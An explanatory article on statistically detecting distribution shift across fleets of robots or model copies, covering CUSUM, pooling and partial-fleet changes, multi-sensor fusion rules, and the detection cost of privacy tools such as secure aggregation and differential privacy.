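# Detecting distribution shift across a fleet of robots or copies of one AI model

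## What one unit can see and what a fleet can see

Distribution shift, or drift, is a change from a reference period in the data a machine-learning model receives in use, or in the relation between those data and the correct outputs. For example, a warehouse robot may start to encounter a new kind of packaging. Its model still produces movements, but a larger share of them fail. Nothing crashes, so the operator has to find the change in the statistics and distinguish it from chance variation.

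A unit is one deployed robot, device, client or model instance that produces its own data. A fleet is all the units that run the same or nearly the same model and report to one operator. A single unit often produces too little data to tell whether anything has changed, and pooling data across the fleet usually solves this but introduces other errors.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 two-armed robots that shared one policy, the trained model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In a one-day run, the robots made 9,834 attempts to pack a phone into its box. The slowest robot completed 45 attempts and the fastest completed 222. Human operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

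### Kinds of shift, and what a unit can report

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) classifies shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y has changed. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, as when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. In a label shift, the label frequencies p(y) change, but the inputs for each label look the same as before. For example, a sorting robot might get more fragile parcels, with no change in what fragile parcels look like. In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but p(y|x), the right answer for a given input, changes, as when a warehouse redefines which parcels count as fragile.

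A unit can always report statistics of its inputs, since that takes no labels. These statistics normally pick up a label shift too, because a new mix of labels brings a new mix of images. They miss a pure concept shift, however harmful it is, and they also react to harmless changes. *WATCH* (2025) gives the example of a medical model for which a mild drift towards young adult patients is benign, but a much older population, or a new microbial strain that is especially severe in children, is harmful. Its monitor runs a separate test on the inputs alone beside its main test. If only the main test raises an alarm, that suggests a concept shift. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) also object that input comparisons for models of tabular data react to harmless changes, and *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) had earlier found high false-positive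 rates in detectors of this type.

A unit can also report how confident its model is, or how well its repeated answers agree. These measures don't need labels either, but they can be badly misleading. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, followed a language model through 100-turn conversations in which its accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08 while the similarity of its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The model had settled into a wrong account of the task and kept repeating it. Some label-free monitors try to avoid both problems. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents one that aims to flag only input changes that lower performance. It is light enough for small devices, and the operator sets its false-positive rate. It is guaranteed to catch these harmful changes only under certain assumptions about the shift.

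Errors are the most direct signal. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests the error rate itself. The test keeps running while the data are compatible with acceptable performance, and its design caps the probability of a false alarm. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) updates a robot's failure score from the outcome of each episode, because unusual inputs need not cause failure. Using errors as the signal requires someone or something to judge the outcomes.

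An operator can count how often a human has to step in. In *ARMADA* (2025), several robots work in parallel and request human help when a failure detector fires, and the human intervention rate is one of the measures of success. The rate is convenient, but a drop is ambiguous because the robots may be failing less often or the detector may be missing more failures.

### Alarms, delays and Page's running sum

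Suppose a robot attempts 20 tasks a day and normally fails at 2% of them, but after some change it fails at 3%. The detection delay is the time, or the number of samples, between the change and the alarm. A false alarm is one raised before any change has happened. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) measures false alarms by the average run length, which is the expected time to a false alarm when nothing ever changes. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens both the delay and the average run length, so an operator who wants faster detection has to accept more frequent false alarms.

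The oldest method in common use is Walter Shewhart's control chart, from factory quality control. It checks each new batch of measurements by itself and raises an alarm when the batch falls outside fixed limits. For the robot, the rule might be to raise an alarm on any day with four or more failures in 20 tasks. At a 2% failure rate, such a day comes about once in 1,670 days, so false alarms are rare. At 3%, it comes about once in 375 days, so a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3% would go unnoticed for about a year on average.

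The chart wastes information, because three failures today and three yesterday count for nothing. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace the remedy to the statistician E. S. Page, who proposed in 1954 to accumulate the evidence. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, follows the recursion

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + log[f₁(xₜ)/f₀(xₜ)]), with W₀ = 0,

where f₀ gives the probability of the observation xₜ before the change and f₁ its probability after. The logarithm is the log-likelihood ratio, positive when the observation fits the changed state better. CUSUM raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold.

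In the robot's case, each failure adds log(0.03/0.02), or 0.405, and each success subtracts 0.0103, so about 40 successes cancel one failure. A robot with a 2% failure rate has 49 successes for every failure, so its sum keeps falling back to zero. At 3% it has only 32, and the sum climbs. Without the reset at zero, a long good record would push the sum far below zero, and after a later decline the sum would first have to climb back.

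CUSUM is well regarded because raising its threshold reduces false alarms much faster than it adds delay. The average run length, meaning the average time to a false alarm, grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only linearly. According to Xie and colleagues, a threshold of |log α| holds the false-alarm rate to about α, and the delay is then roughly |log α| divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average evidence per observation after the change. For a rise from 2% to 3%, that average is only 0.0022 per task. Making the run length ten times as long therefore adds about 1,040 tasks to the delay, which is 52 days for one robot and two and a half hours for a fleet of 500. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a related procedure, Shiryaev's, on a much larger change. Raising the threshold cut the probability of a false alarm from 5.9% to 0.00056%, about ten-thousandfold,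 while the mean delay rose from 8.9 observations to 27.6.

CUSUM requires the operator to specify in advance the change it should detect. A sum tuned to a 3% failure rate hardly rises if the true new rate is 2.5%.

### One robot against five hundred

A simpler calculation shows what pooling is worth. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the statistics handbook of the US standards agency, gives the number of trials n that a one-sided test needs to detect a rise in a failure rate from p₀ to p₁:

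n = [(a√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + c√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The value of a sets how far the observed rate must rise above its expected value to trigger an alarm, and c sets the power, the probability of catching a real change. With a = 3 (a "3-sigma" threshold, which chance alone crosses about once in 740 tests) and c = 0.84 (80% power), detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3% takes 3,176 trials. That many trials would produce about 64 failures on average at the old rate and 95 at the new one, and the alarm threshold is about 87 failures.

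The robot needs 159 days for those trials. A fleet of 500 such robots attempts 10,000 tasks a day and completes them in under eight hours, if the robots work around the clock and all changed at the same time. The calculation also depends on their failures being independent, and a shared software update or storm can easily make them correlated.

The 96 packing robots come close to this imaginary fleet, with 9,834 attempts in a day. Evaluations of robot policies are usually far smaller. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the final packing policy failed in two of 120 trials, a success rate of 98.3%. The 95% Wilson interval for its failure rate runs from 0.5% to 5.9%. The 120 trials are enough to show that the policy beats its predecessor, which succeeded 79.2% of the time, but too few to detect a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3%.

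The same arithmetic holds for conversations. Şenol derives a similar bound, in which the smallest detectable drop in accuracy shrinks with the square root of the number of conversations pooled, and then simulates detectors on 100-turn conversations that start at 0.8 accuracy. With one conversation, the detectors could reliably detect only a drop of about 0.5. Pooling six conversations lowered this to 0.2, and pooling eighteen lowered it to 0.1. The real declines they were meant to find were between 0.1 and 0.3, so a monitor limited to one conversation had little chance of detecting them.

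### A change in a few robots

All this assumes that every robot changed. Often only some have, perhaps those with a worn gripper or those in one building. The affected fraction is the share of units whose data or accuracy has changed. If it is 5%, then 25 of the 500 robots have a 3% failure rate, the others stay at 2%, and the fleet average rises from 2% to 2.05%. The change to detect is now one-twentieth as large. Because the formula divides by the square of the change, the required sample grows with the inverse square of the affected fraction, here almost 400-fold.

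| Robots affected | Fleet average after the change | Days for the fleet average to show it | Days if the operator knew which robots to pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (100%) | 3.00% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 50 (10%) | 2.10% | 29 | 3 |
| 25 (5%) | 2.05% | 116 | 6 |
| 5 (1%) | 2.01% | 2,900 (about eight years) | 32 |

The last column shows that the fleet's data contain the evidence, but averaging obscures it with noise from the healthy robots. Testing one affected robot alone still takes 159 days, so when fewer than about 21 of the 500 have changed, the fleet average detects the change more slowly than a single affected robot's own record. A pooled CUSUM tuned to 3% does even worse, because its sum keeps falling at 2.05%. Statistics designed for a partly affected fleet recover much of this loss.

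Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, measured the effect on simulated loan applications by changing the correct decision for only one randomly chosen subgroup. When the subgroup made up 2% of the data, the model's accuracy within it fell to zero, while its overall accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Four standard detectors that monitor the model's errors were nearly perfect once the subgroup reached about 10% of the data, but none was satisfactory below that. Almost all the failures were missed changes, and the rate of false alarms hardly depended on the subgroup's size. The study used subgroups of records rather than machines, but averaging hides a local change in the same way in a fleet.

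One remedy is to use scarce labels where drift seems likely. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) tests this on drift confined to 1% of the data, dividing the labels between a suspicious region and the rest. When the drift was very local or weak, concentrating labels heavily in the suspicious region usually gave the fastest detection. When the drift was gradual, too much concentration could make detection worse, because the method initially directed labels toward random errors.

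A fleet average can also change when no unit has. If the operator adds 100 robots at a difficult site where 8% of tasks have always failed, the failure rate across the fleet, now 600 robots, rises from 2% to 3%. This is a mix shift, a change in who is in the fleet. It looks the same as a real decline in performance in the pooled failure rate, so the operator has to compare each robot or site with its own past.

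### Five hundred separate tests

An operator watching a whole fleet also sees more false alarms. If each of the 500 robots runs its own daily test with a 0.1% false-alarm probability, and nothing is wrong, the operator of a single robot can expect one false alarm every 1,000 days. The fleet's operator can expect one every two days.

The usual fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm probability by the number of tests. To get the whole fleet back to one false alarm in 1,000 days, each robot's threshold has to rise from 3.1 standard deviations to 4.6. Separate testing still finds an affected robot, but by the formula above it now takes about 311 days instead of about 166.

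The number of tests grows with the number of days and input features, as well as the number of robots. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how this affects five common detectors of input drift, using a public census table with 14 features. On each of 30 simulated days, the detectors compared a new random batch with a reference set from the same table, so every alarm was false. Singh repeated each set-up with five random seeds.

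The population stability index (PSI), which is popular in industry, sorts values into ten bins and compares the share in each bin with the reference. It raised false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 samples, on 29 days with 100, on 12.2 with 150 and on 1.6 with 200. Its usual alarm threshold of 0.2 does not change with batch size, and in a small batch sampling noise alone can push the index above it. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, raised false alarms on only 0.2 to 0.4 days over the same range of batch sizes.

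That second figure looks too good. At the 5% level Singh used, a single test should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30, and there were 14 features to test. The Bonferroni results are doubtful too. Singh writes that the correction cut false alarms substantially, but the detailed tables list the same counts with and without it. The corrected level is also wrong for 14 features, because 0.007 is 0.05 divided by seven, and dividing by 14 gives 0.0036. The PSI result does not depend on any of this.

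A low false-alarm count does not by itself make a test useful, either. Maximum mean discrepancy, a test that compares all features jointly, averaged at most 0.4 false-alarm days at any batch size, but it missed every shift that Singh injected, including a 20-year shift in people's ages. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test caught that shift on 90% of days and a five-year shift on 30%. PSI became usable at roughly 200 samples per batch. A robot that handles 20 tasks a day collects that many in ten days, and the fleet of 500 collects them in half an hour.

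## Combining many sensors into one alarm, from 1954 to the 2010s

Page designed CUSUM for a single stream of measurements, and most of the theory dealt with single streams until the 1980s. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM's worst-case delay is close to the shortest possible when false alarms are rare, and Moustakides showed in 1986 that no rule with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay.

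Detecting a change with several sensors is harder if they cannot share all their measurements. Teneketzis and Varaiya (1984), in *The decentralized quickest detection problem*, studied the smallest case, in which two detectors make independent observations of a system and decide separately when it has jumped from one state to another, but a single cost depends on both decisions. Each detector should still use a threshold, as it would alone, but the thresholds now vary over time, and finding them requires solving two coupled sets of equations.

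Later work mostly adopted an arrangement that Veeravalli introduced in *Decentralized quickest change detection* (2001). At each time step, every sensor takes a measurement and sends a message to a fusion center, the server that decides whether to raise an alarm. The messages have to be short because sending them by radio uses battery power and bandwidth. Veeravalli also let the fusion center report back to the sensors what the others had sent, and found that this improved detection very little, at least in this simple model, where the change affects all the sensors at the same moment.

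The same arrangement suits disease surveillance. *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (Liu, Zhang and Mei, 2016) gives the example of BioSense, a platform of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. BioSense draws on daily summaries from state and local health departments and many hospitals, too many for one central server to handle comfortably.

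### What a sensor sends

If bandwidth is not limited, the sensors can send their raw data to the fusion center, which then runs the centralized CUSUM, as Banerjee and Veeravalli (2014) call it in *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection in a Decentralized System*. At each time step, it adds up the log-likelihood ratios of all the sensors and applies Page's recursion to the totals. The delay formula for one sensor still holds, with the sensors' Kullback-Leibler divergences added together, and no other rule has a shorter delay in the limit of rare false alarms. If 100 identical sensors all change, the delay is about a hundredth of the delay with one sensor.

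A sensor with less bandwidth can quantize its measurements, rounding each to one of a few levels. One way is to divide the range of possible likelihood ratios into intervals, compute each measurement's ratio, and send the number of the interval it falls in. Mei (2005), in *Information bounds and quickest change detection in decentralized decision systems*, proved that this method is asymptotically optimal for sensors that do not store past measurements. In Gaussian noise, it increases the detection delay by at most 57% compared with sending raw data, and adds no delay if the signal at some sensors is strong enough.

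The 57% comes from comparing a one-bit message with a raw measurement. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the mean rises from 0 to a small value μ. A raw measurement then provides μ²/2 of evidence on average. If the sensor reports only whether the measurement is positive, the probability of a positive report rises from 0.5 by about μ/√(2π), and each report provides about μ²/π of evidence on average. The fusion center therefore needs about π/2, or 1.57, times as many one-bit reports as raw measurements. A robot that records each task as a success or a failure avoids this loss because its measurement is already one bit.

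A sensor with memory can run its own CUSUM and send the current value to the fusion center. This condenses a long record into one number but omits when the evidence began to build up, so the fusion center cannot determine from it whether many sensors changed together. The sensor can send even less data by reporting a single bit for whether the value is above a threshold, but this omits how far the value is from the threshold.

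In simulations with Gaussian and Poisson data, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli found that these one-bit local alarms did worse than one-bit quantized measurements unless the false-alarm rate was unreasonably small (*Asymptotically optimal quickest change detection in distributed sensor systems*, 2008). In theory, the alarms can do better than quantized measurements, because a suitable rule for combining them matches the detection delay of raw data as false alarms become rare. For an operator who can accept a false alarm every month or so, the simulations are a better guide than this limit theorem.

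Sensors may need to limit their measurements as well as their messages. Taking only every second sample roughly doubles the detection delay. Banerjee and Veeravalli let a sensor skip samples only when the evidence points away from a change. If the sensor's running sum falls below zero, it stops measuring, raises the sum by a small fixed amount at each time step, and starts measuring again when the sum is back at zero. Sensors can skip any fixed fraction of samples before the change this way and still match the centralized CUSUM asymptotically. For a related single-sensor method, Veeravalli and Banerjee report that in simulations the delay stayed within 10% of the best possible while the number of observations fell by more than half. An operator who pays people to judge a robot's work could ration their labels on the same principle.

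### Alarm at the first report, or when all agree

The simplest way to combine local alarms is to act on the first one. Fellouris and Sokolov (2014), in *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection*, call this rule the multichart CUSUM. Each sensor contacts the fusion center at most once, and the rule is asymptotically optimal if exactly one sensor changes. It is very inefficient when a moderate or large number change, because it ignores sensors below their thresholds, even if ninety of them are just below. Fellouris and Sokolov also show that when the sensors differ from one another, some reasonable-looking choices of thresholds lose even the asymptotic guarantee.

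The scheme in Mei's 2005 paper does the opposite, raising an alarm only when all the local sums are above their thresholds at the same time. This requirement allows the thresholds to be very low. If the centralized CUSUM would use a threshold of A, each of L identical sensors can use A/L. When nothing has changed, the probability that a given local sum is above A/L at a given moment is roughly e^(−A/L), so the probability that all L sums are above it is roughly e^(−A), about the same as for the centralized sum to be above A. After a change, each local sum has to climb only 1/L as far as the centralized sum. The delay is therefore asymptotically the same as with raw data, although each sensor sends only an occasional bit.

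The argument fails with realistic numbers. For one false alarm in 5,000 time steps, A is about 8.5, which gives each of 100 sensors a threshold of 0.085. A single measurement can move a sensor's sum above or below that threshold, so the fusion center has to wait until all 100 sums happen to be above it at the same time. Mei warned that the procedure may perform poorly in practice because it converges slowly to its theoretical performance.

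The unanimous rule also requires every sensor to change. If 5% of a fleet has a worn gripper, the healthy robots' sums keep falling back to zero and prevent the alarm.

### The sum, the maximum and 100 robots

Mei (2010), in *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams*, proposed a rule for detecting changes that affect only some of the streams. Each sensor runs its own CUSUM, and the fusion center raises an alarm when the sum of the current values reaches a threshold. A centralized CUSUM instead adds the evidence from all sensors before resetting the total at zero, so negative evidence from healthy sensors cancels positive evidence from affected ones. In Mei's rule, each sensor's CUSUM resets at zero before the addition, so a healthy sensor can add noise but cannot cancel evidence from the others.

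Mei proved that the rule asymptotically minimizes the detection delay for every possible combination of affected streams. It also works if the sensors change at different times. But the noise from many healthy sensors adds up, and at ordinary false-alarm rates it can hide a change in a few affected ones.

The alternative is to watch only the largest local statistic. If all the sensors have the same threshold, this is the same as acting on the first alarm. According to Liu and colleagues, the maximum works well when one or very few streams change, and the sum works well only when many do.

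Suppose each robot in a fleet of 100 reports a daily z-score, which is its result minus its usual average, divided by the standard error. When nothing has changed, each score is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The fusion center can use the largest score or a scaled sum, the total of the scores divided by √100, which has the same distribution as each score. To limit false alarms to about one every 740 days, the threshold must be 3.0 for the scaled sum and, by the Bonferroni correction for 100 scores, about 4.2 for the largest score.

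Now suppose a software update shifts every robot's score by 0.3. The expected total is 30, so the scaled sum averages 3.0 and has an even chance of raising the alarm on the first day. The largest of the 100 normal scores rises only from about 2.5 to about 2.8 on average, and its chance of passing its alarm threshold of 4.2 is about 0.5%.

If instead two robots shift by 5 and the other 98 don't change, the expected total is only 10, which scales to 1.0, and the sum has about a 2% chance of raising an alarm. The two shifted robots have scores of around 5, so the maximum has about a 95% chance of exceeding 4.2. Either change is easy to detect with the right statistic, but the operator rarely knows in advance which to expect.

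### A mixture for an unknown affected fraction

Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, designed a statistic for detecting a change that affects an unknown subset of sensors. Their model assumes that measurements are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before the change. At some unknown time, the means of those sensors rise by unknown amounts.

For each sensor n and each possible change time k, the fusion center adds up the measurements since k and divides by √(t − k), where t is the present. The result, Uₙ, is a z-score for the period since k. Negative values become zero, which gives Uₙ⁺. The statistic is

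max over k < t of Σₙ log(1 − p₀ + p₀ exp[(Uₙ⁺)²/2]),

and the alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold. The term (Uₙ⁺)²/2 is the log-likelihood ratio for the size of shift that best fits the sensor's data, so nobody has to specify the size in advance. The number p₀ is an assumed affected fraction. The expression in the logarithm averages two possibilities: with probability 1 − p₀ the sensor has not changed and its likelihood ratio is 1, and with probability p₀ it has changed.

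The mixture discounts weak evidence heavily and strong evidence slightly. With p₀ = 0.1, a sensor with a z-score of 1 contributes 0.06 instead of 0.5, and a z-score of 5 contributes 10.2 instead of 12.5. In the one-day example with 100 robots, where there is no change time to search over, the mixture averages about 5.3 on a normal day, with a standard deviation of 2.0. If two robots shift by 5, it averages about 27, roughly 11 standard deviations above normal. If all of them shift by 0.3, it averages 9.2, only two standard deviations above normal, so the plain sum is still better for a faint change that affects every robot.

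Xie and Siegmund compared the rules in simulations with 100 sensors. They set each threshold for an average run length of about 5,000 time steps and shifted the affected sensors by one standard deviation. The table gives the mean delay in time steps.

| Sensors affected | Maximum | Sum of local CUSUMs | Mixture, p₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 23.0 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
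| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The maximum is fastest only when a single sensor changes, and the mixture is fastest when three or more change. The simulations favor the mixture, since the data fit its assumptions and all the affected sensors change at once. According to Xie and Siegmund, the sum does worse partly because it makes no use of this common change time. The sum could be the better choice when sensors change at different times.

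The value of p₀ does not matter very much. Guessing too high seems to do less harm than guessing too low, and an operator who cannot estimate it can run two versions with different values side by side. In a simulation with 400 sensors, two of which shifted by one standard deviation, a pair of mixtures with p₀ at 0.02 and 0.33 detected the change in 22.9 steps, compared with 27.1 for a single mixture at 0.1.

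Fellouris and Sokolov later explained both findings by comparing each rule with an ideal one that knows which sensors will change. All the delays grow as false alarms become rarer. For Mei's sum, the ratio of its delay to the ideal rule's approaches one, but the difference in time steps may keep growing. For the mixture, the difference stays bounded for any p₀. They also showed that, despite its origin, p₀ cannot be interpreted in this rule as the actual proportion of affected sensors.

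The mixture's practical drawback is that the fusion center has to search over possible change times, so it needs the raw measurements and must store a window of them for every sensor (200 time steps in the simulations). Liu and colleagues considered this too demanding for monitoring many streams over a long time. Their alternative keeps the local CUSUMs and shrinks them before adding them up. The fusion center can ignore every sum below a cutoff, subtract the cutoff from every sum and drop the negative results, or add only the r largest sums. With a cutoff, a sensor whose sum is low doesn't have to send anything. This kind of silence saves bandwidth and also improves detection, because the silent sensors are mostly the ones that would have contributed only noise. Veeravalli and Banerjee call the improvement in detection surprising.

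The cutoff, or r, still has to suit the number of affected sensors. *Efficient Global Monitoring Statistics for High-Dimensional Data* (2017) criticizes cutoffs fixed in advance because detection power depends on them, and instead uses the quantiles of the local statistics to handle both few and many abnormal streams. In *An adaptive approach for online monitoring of large-scale data streams*, Cao and Zhang (2025) estimate the number of changed streams from the data using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the streams it flags.

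All these rules are designed to detect a sudden jump, but a gripper wears out gradually. Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, adapted the mixture to gradual change. They assumed that after the change, the means of an unknown subset of sensors drift up or down at unknown rates, so their statistic accumulates evidence for a slope instead of a step.

### When sensors change at different times

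Most of the theory so far assumes that the affected sensors change together. Hadjiliadis, Zhang and Poor dropped this assumption in *One shot schemes for decentralized quickest change detection* (2008) and aimed to detect the earliest change at any sensor. In a one-shot scheme, each sensor runs a CUSUM and contacts the fusion center only once, when its sum reaches the threshold. The fusion center raises the alarm at the first message.

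They proved that this minimal scheme is asymptotically optimal. Its delay exceeds the best possible by at most (2/μ²) log N, where N is the number of sensors and μ is the strength of the signal. For 100 sensors and μ = 1, the gap is at most 9.2 time units. As false alarms become rarer, the delay grows but the gap does not, so the gap becomes negligible relative to the delay.

The gap is this size because a hundred healthy sensors produce false alarms about 100 times as often as one. The average run length grows exponentially with the threshold, so raising every threshold by log 100 offsets the increase. After a change, the affected sum climbs by μ²/2 per unit of time on average, so it takes about (2/μ²) log 100 more units of time to reach the higher threshold.

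The proof assumes that the sensors' observations are independent and follow Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a running total of noisy measurements. It also assumes a finite number of sensors and a signal of the same known strength at each one. The paper leaves correlated sensors as an open problem.

The result depends even more on measuring delay by the worst case over all possible change times. In the worst case, one sensor changes long before the rest, so the others add no evidence. The theorem is therefore compatible with the table above, where all 100 sensors changed at once and waiting for the largest statistic took 7.2 steps, compared with 2.0 for the mixture. Kurt and Wang (2017), in *Multi-Sensor Sequential Change Detection with Unknown Change Propagation Pattern*, criticize one-shot schemes because using information from all the sensors may shorten the delay.

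Kurt and Wang study changes that spread, such as a crack in a bridge that reaches one sensor after another or a disease that reaches people at different times. In their model, the change starts at one sensor and spreads to all the others at random intervals. Earlier work assumed that the order was known, which would fit a software update that an operator releases site by site, but not a fault that spreads by an unknown route.

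If the order in which the sensors change is unknown, there are L! possible orders for L sensors, or about 3.6 million for ten. Kurt and Wang derive the structure of the optimal rule, but computing it is impractical. They propose a test that treats the order as unknown and prove that it is asymptotically optimal under certain conditions. They also give a method that estimates the order as the data arrive, which needs much less computation. In their simulations, the proposed methods came close to the optimum. For the same amount of communication, detection also improved when the sensors sent messages only after their local statistics had crossed preset levels, instead of at regular intervals. The model still requires the operator to know the distributions before and after the change, how often changes start, and how fast they spread.

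### Assumptions that later work had to drop

Later methods first relaxed the assumption that the distributions are known. Xie and Siegmund point out that Mei's sum loses its asymptotic optimality if it assumes the wrong distribution for the data before or after the change. Their mixture method estimates the size of the shift but still assumes normal data. *Robust Change Detection for Large-Scale Data Streams* (2019) transforms the likelihood to give less weight to outliers, which can push an ordinary CUSUM over its threshold when nothing has changed. *Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models* (2023) treats the number of affected streams, which streams they are, and the new distribution's parameter as unknown, and averages the evidence over the possibilities.

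According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, the distribution before the change is less of a problem because changes are rare and the operator has time to estimate that distribution. This is plausible for a fixed sensor on a bridge, but a robot that moves between sites or gets new software every month may not stay in one state long enough.

The assumption that sensors are independent is harder to drop. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that without some such assumption, finding the best decentralized rule is computationally intractable even for a single yes-or-no decision. Liu and colleagues defend the assumption by suggesting that operators first model the normal variation that sensors share, such as the effect of the weather, and then monitor what the model leaves unexplained. This works for shared causes the operator has modeled, but not for a new one that affects many units at once.

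The proofs also tend to hold the number of sensors fixed while the average run length to a false alarm goes to infinity, as Chan (2015) observes of earlier work by Tartakovsky and Veeravalli. A fleet operator, however, usually has thousands of units and can tolerate a false alarm every few weeks.

Finally, nearly all of these rules are designed to raise an alarm when any sensor changes. This is right for an intruder or a chemical leak, which only one sensor may be close enough to detect. In a fleet of 10,000 robots, however, some camera is always dirty and some gripper is always wearing out, so even a perfect detector of this kind would sound almost continuously. The operator needs to know when a problem has spread beyond the usual few robots, so later methods for fleets of devices raise an alarm only when the affected fraction reaches a set minimum.

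## Detecting change without collecting the data, 2018 to 2026

The detectors described so far differ in how much each unit sends, but they all work only if the fusion center is allowed to receive it. That is often not the case for robots in homes, hospitals and customers' warehouses. A home robot's cameras record the people who live there, and a warehouse customer may refuse to let footage leave the building because it shows what the company ships and how much.

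The law also limits pooling. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García, 2026) cites Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organizations to keep no more personal data than their purpose needs, limits how long they may store it, and obliges them to protect it against unauthorized processing. Deleting names is not enough to avoid these requirements. *Locally private online change point detection* (Berrett and Yu, 2021) notes that data sets without names or locations often still contain enough information to identify people.

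Even when an operator has permission to collect all of a fleet's data, bandwidth is a problem. A camera that streams continuously at 5 megabits per second produces 54 gigabytes a day, so 500 robots with three cameras each would send 81 terabytes a day. Recording success or failure for each of a robot's 20 daily tasks takes only 20 bits. A drift monitor can often work from these outcomes or just their total, and several tools let an operator compute a total without seeing the individual values.

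### What each tool hides, and from whom

Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets a server learn the sum of the units' messages without learning any individual message. In the usual design, every pair of robots agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one robot adds to its message and the other subtracts. Suppose robot A had two failures today, robot B had one, and their mask is 734. A sends 736, B sends −733, and the server adds them to get 3. In a fleet of 500, each message contains 499 masks and looks random, but the masks cancel in the total. Practical versions can also remove the masks of a robot that disconnects partway through.

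The total is exact, so a detector that needs only the total loses no accuracy. But exact totals can reveal one robot's count. If 500 robots had 212 failures and the same group without one robot had 209, that robot had three.

Homomorphic encryption is another way to hide the messages. It lets a server compute on encrypted numbers. The robots encrypt their counts, the server adds the encrypted counts, and whoever holds the key decrypts the total. The server must not have the key, because it could then decrypt each robot's count. Addition is fairly fast, but comparisons are much slower, and CUSUM needs two at every step, one for its reset and one for its threshold.

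Differential privacy limits what the result itself reveals. A randomized procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. That factor is 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1, and 148 for ε = 5, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The standard way to achieve it is the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise to a statistic. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution with scale Δ/ε and variance 2(Δ/ε)², where Δ, the statistic's sensitivity, is the most that one record can change it.

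In central differential privacy, a trusted server collects the true data and adds noise to whatever it releases. This protects people from those who see the release, but not from the server. In local differential privacy, each unit adds noise before it sends anything, which protects people from the server too. The simplest local method for a yes-or-no record is randomized response. Each unit reports the true outcome with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and otherwise reports the opposite. When ε is 1, about 73% of reports are true. The operator can't tell which reports are false, but knows the expected share and can correct the average for it.

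An operator can also combine the tools by having each robot add a small share of the noise to its count before masking it for secure aggregation. The total then has about as much noise as a trusted server would have added, and the server never sees an individual count.

Anonymous reporting removes the sender's identity but leaves the measurements unchanged. Sun, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Quickest Change Detection in Anonymous Heterogeneous Sensor Networks*, point out that the fusion center may therefore be able to infer which group of sensors produced a measurement. Perfect anonymity requires all groups to produce the same distribution of data.

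### What privacy costs the 500 robots

Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3% took 3,176 trials, or about a third of a day for the fleet of 500 robots. If the robots report each outcome by randomized response with an epsilon of 1, detection takes about 139,000 trials, or 44 times as many. The fleet would need 14 days to run that many trials, and a single robot would need 19 years.

Two effects multiply to give the factor of 44. The false reports shrink the difference between the two failure rates from 1 percentage point to 0.46, which multiplies the required sample by 4.7. They also add noise. On a normal day the fleet has about 200 real failures in 10,000 tasks, but the server receives about 2,780 failure reports, and this noise multiplies the required sample by another 9.3. The second effect is so large because real failures are rare. The overall factor also depends heavily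 on epsilon. It is 183 at an epsilon of 0.5, 9.4 at 2 and 1.9 at 4.

A trusted server can do much better. The fleet's daily failure count has a variance of 196 when nothing has changed. One outcome can change the count by at most 1, so the server adds Laplace noise with a variance of 2, which raises the total variance by about 1%. If the privacy guarantee has to cover a robot's whole day, the noise needs a variance of 800, because the robot's 20 outcomes can change the count by up to 20. The total variance is then about five times what it would be without noise.

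The robots can also add the noise themselves, each to its own daily count. To protect one outcome, this needs a much smaller sample than randomized response, because each robot adds noise once a day instead of 20 times. The table applies the same sample-size formula to each arrangement, with an epsilon of 1.

| What the server receives | What the noise protects | Days to detect a rise from 2% to 3% |
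|---|---|---|
| True outcomes, no noise in the release | Nothing | 0.3 |
| True outcomes, noise added to the fleet's count | One outcome | 0.3 |
| True outcomes, noise added to the fleet's count | A robot's whole day | 1.5 |
| Each robot's count, with noise | One outcome | 1.8 |
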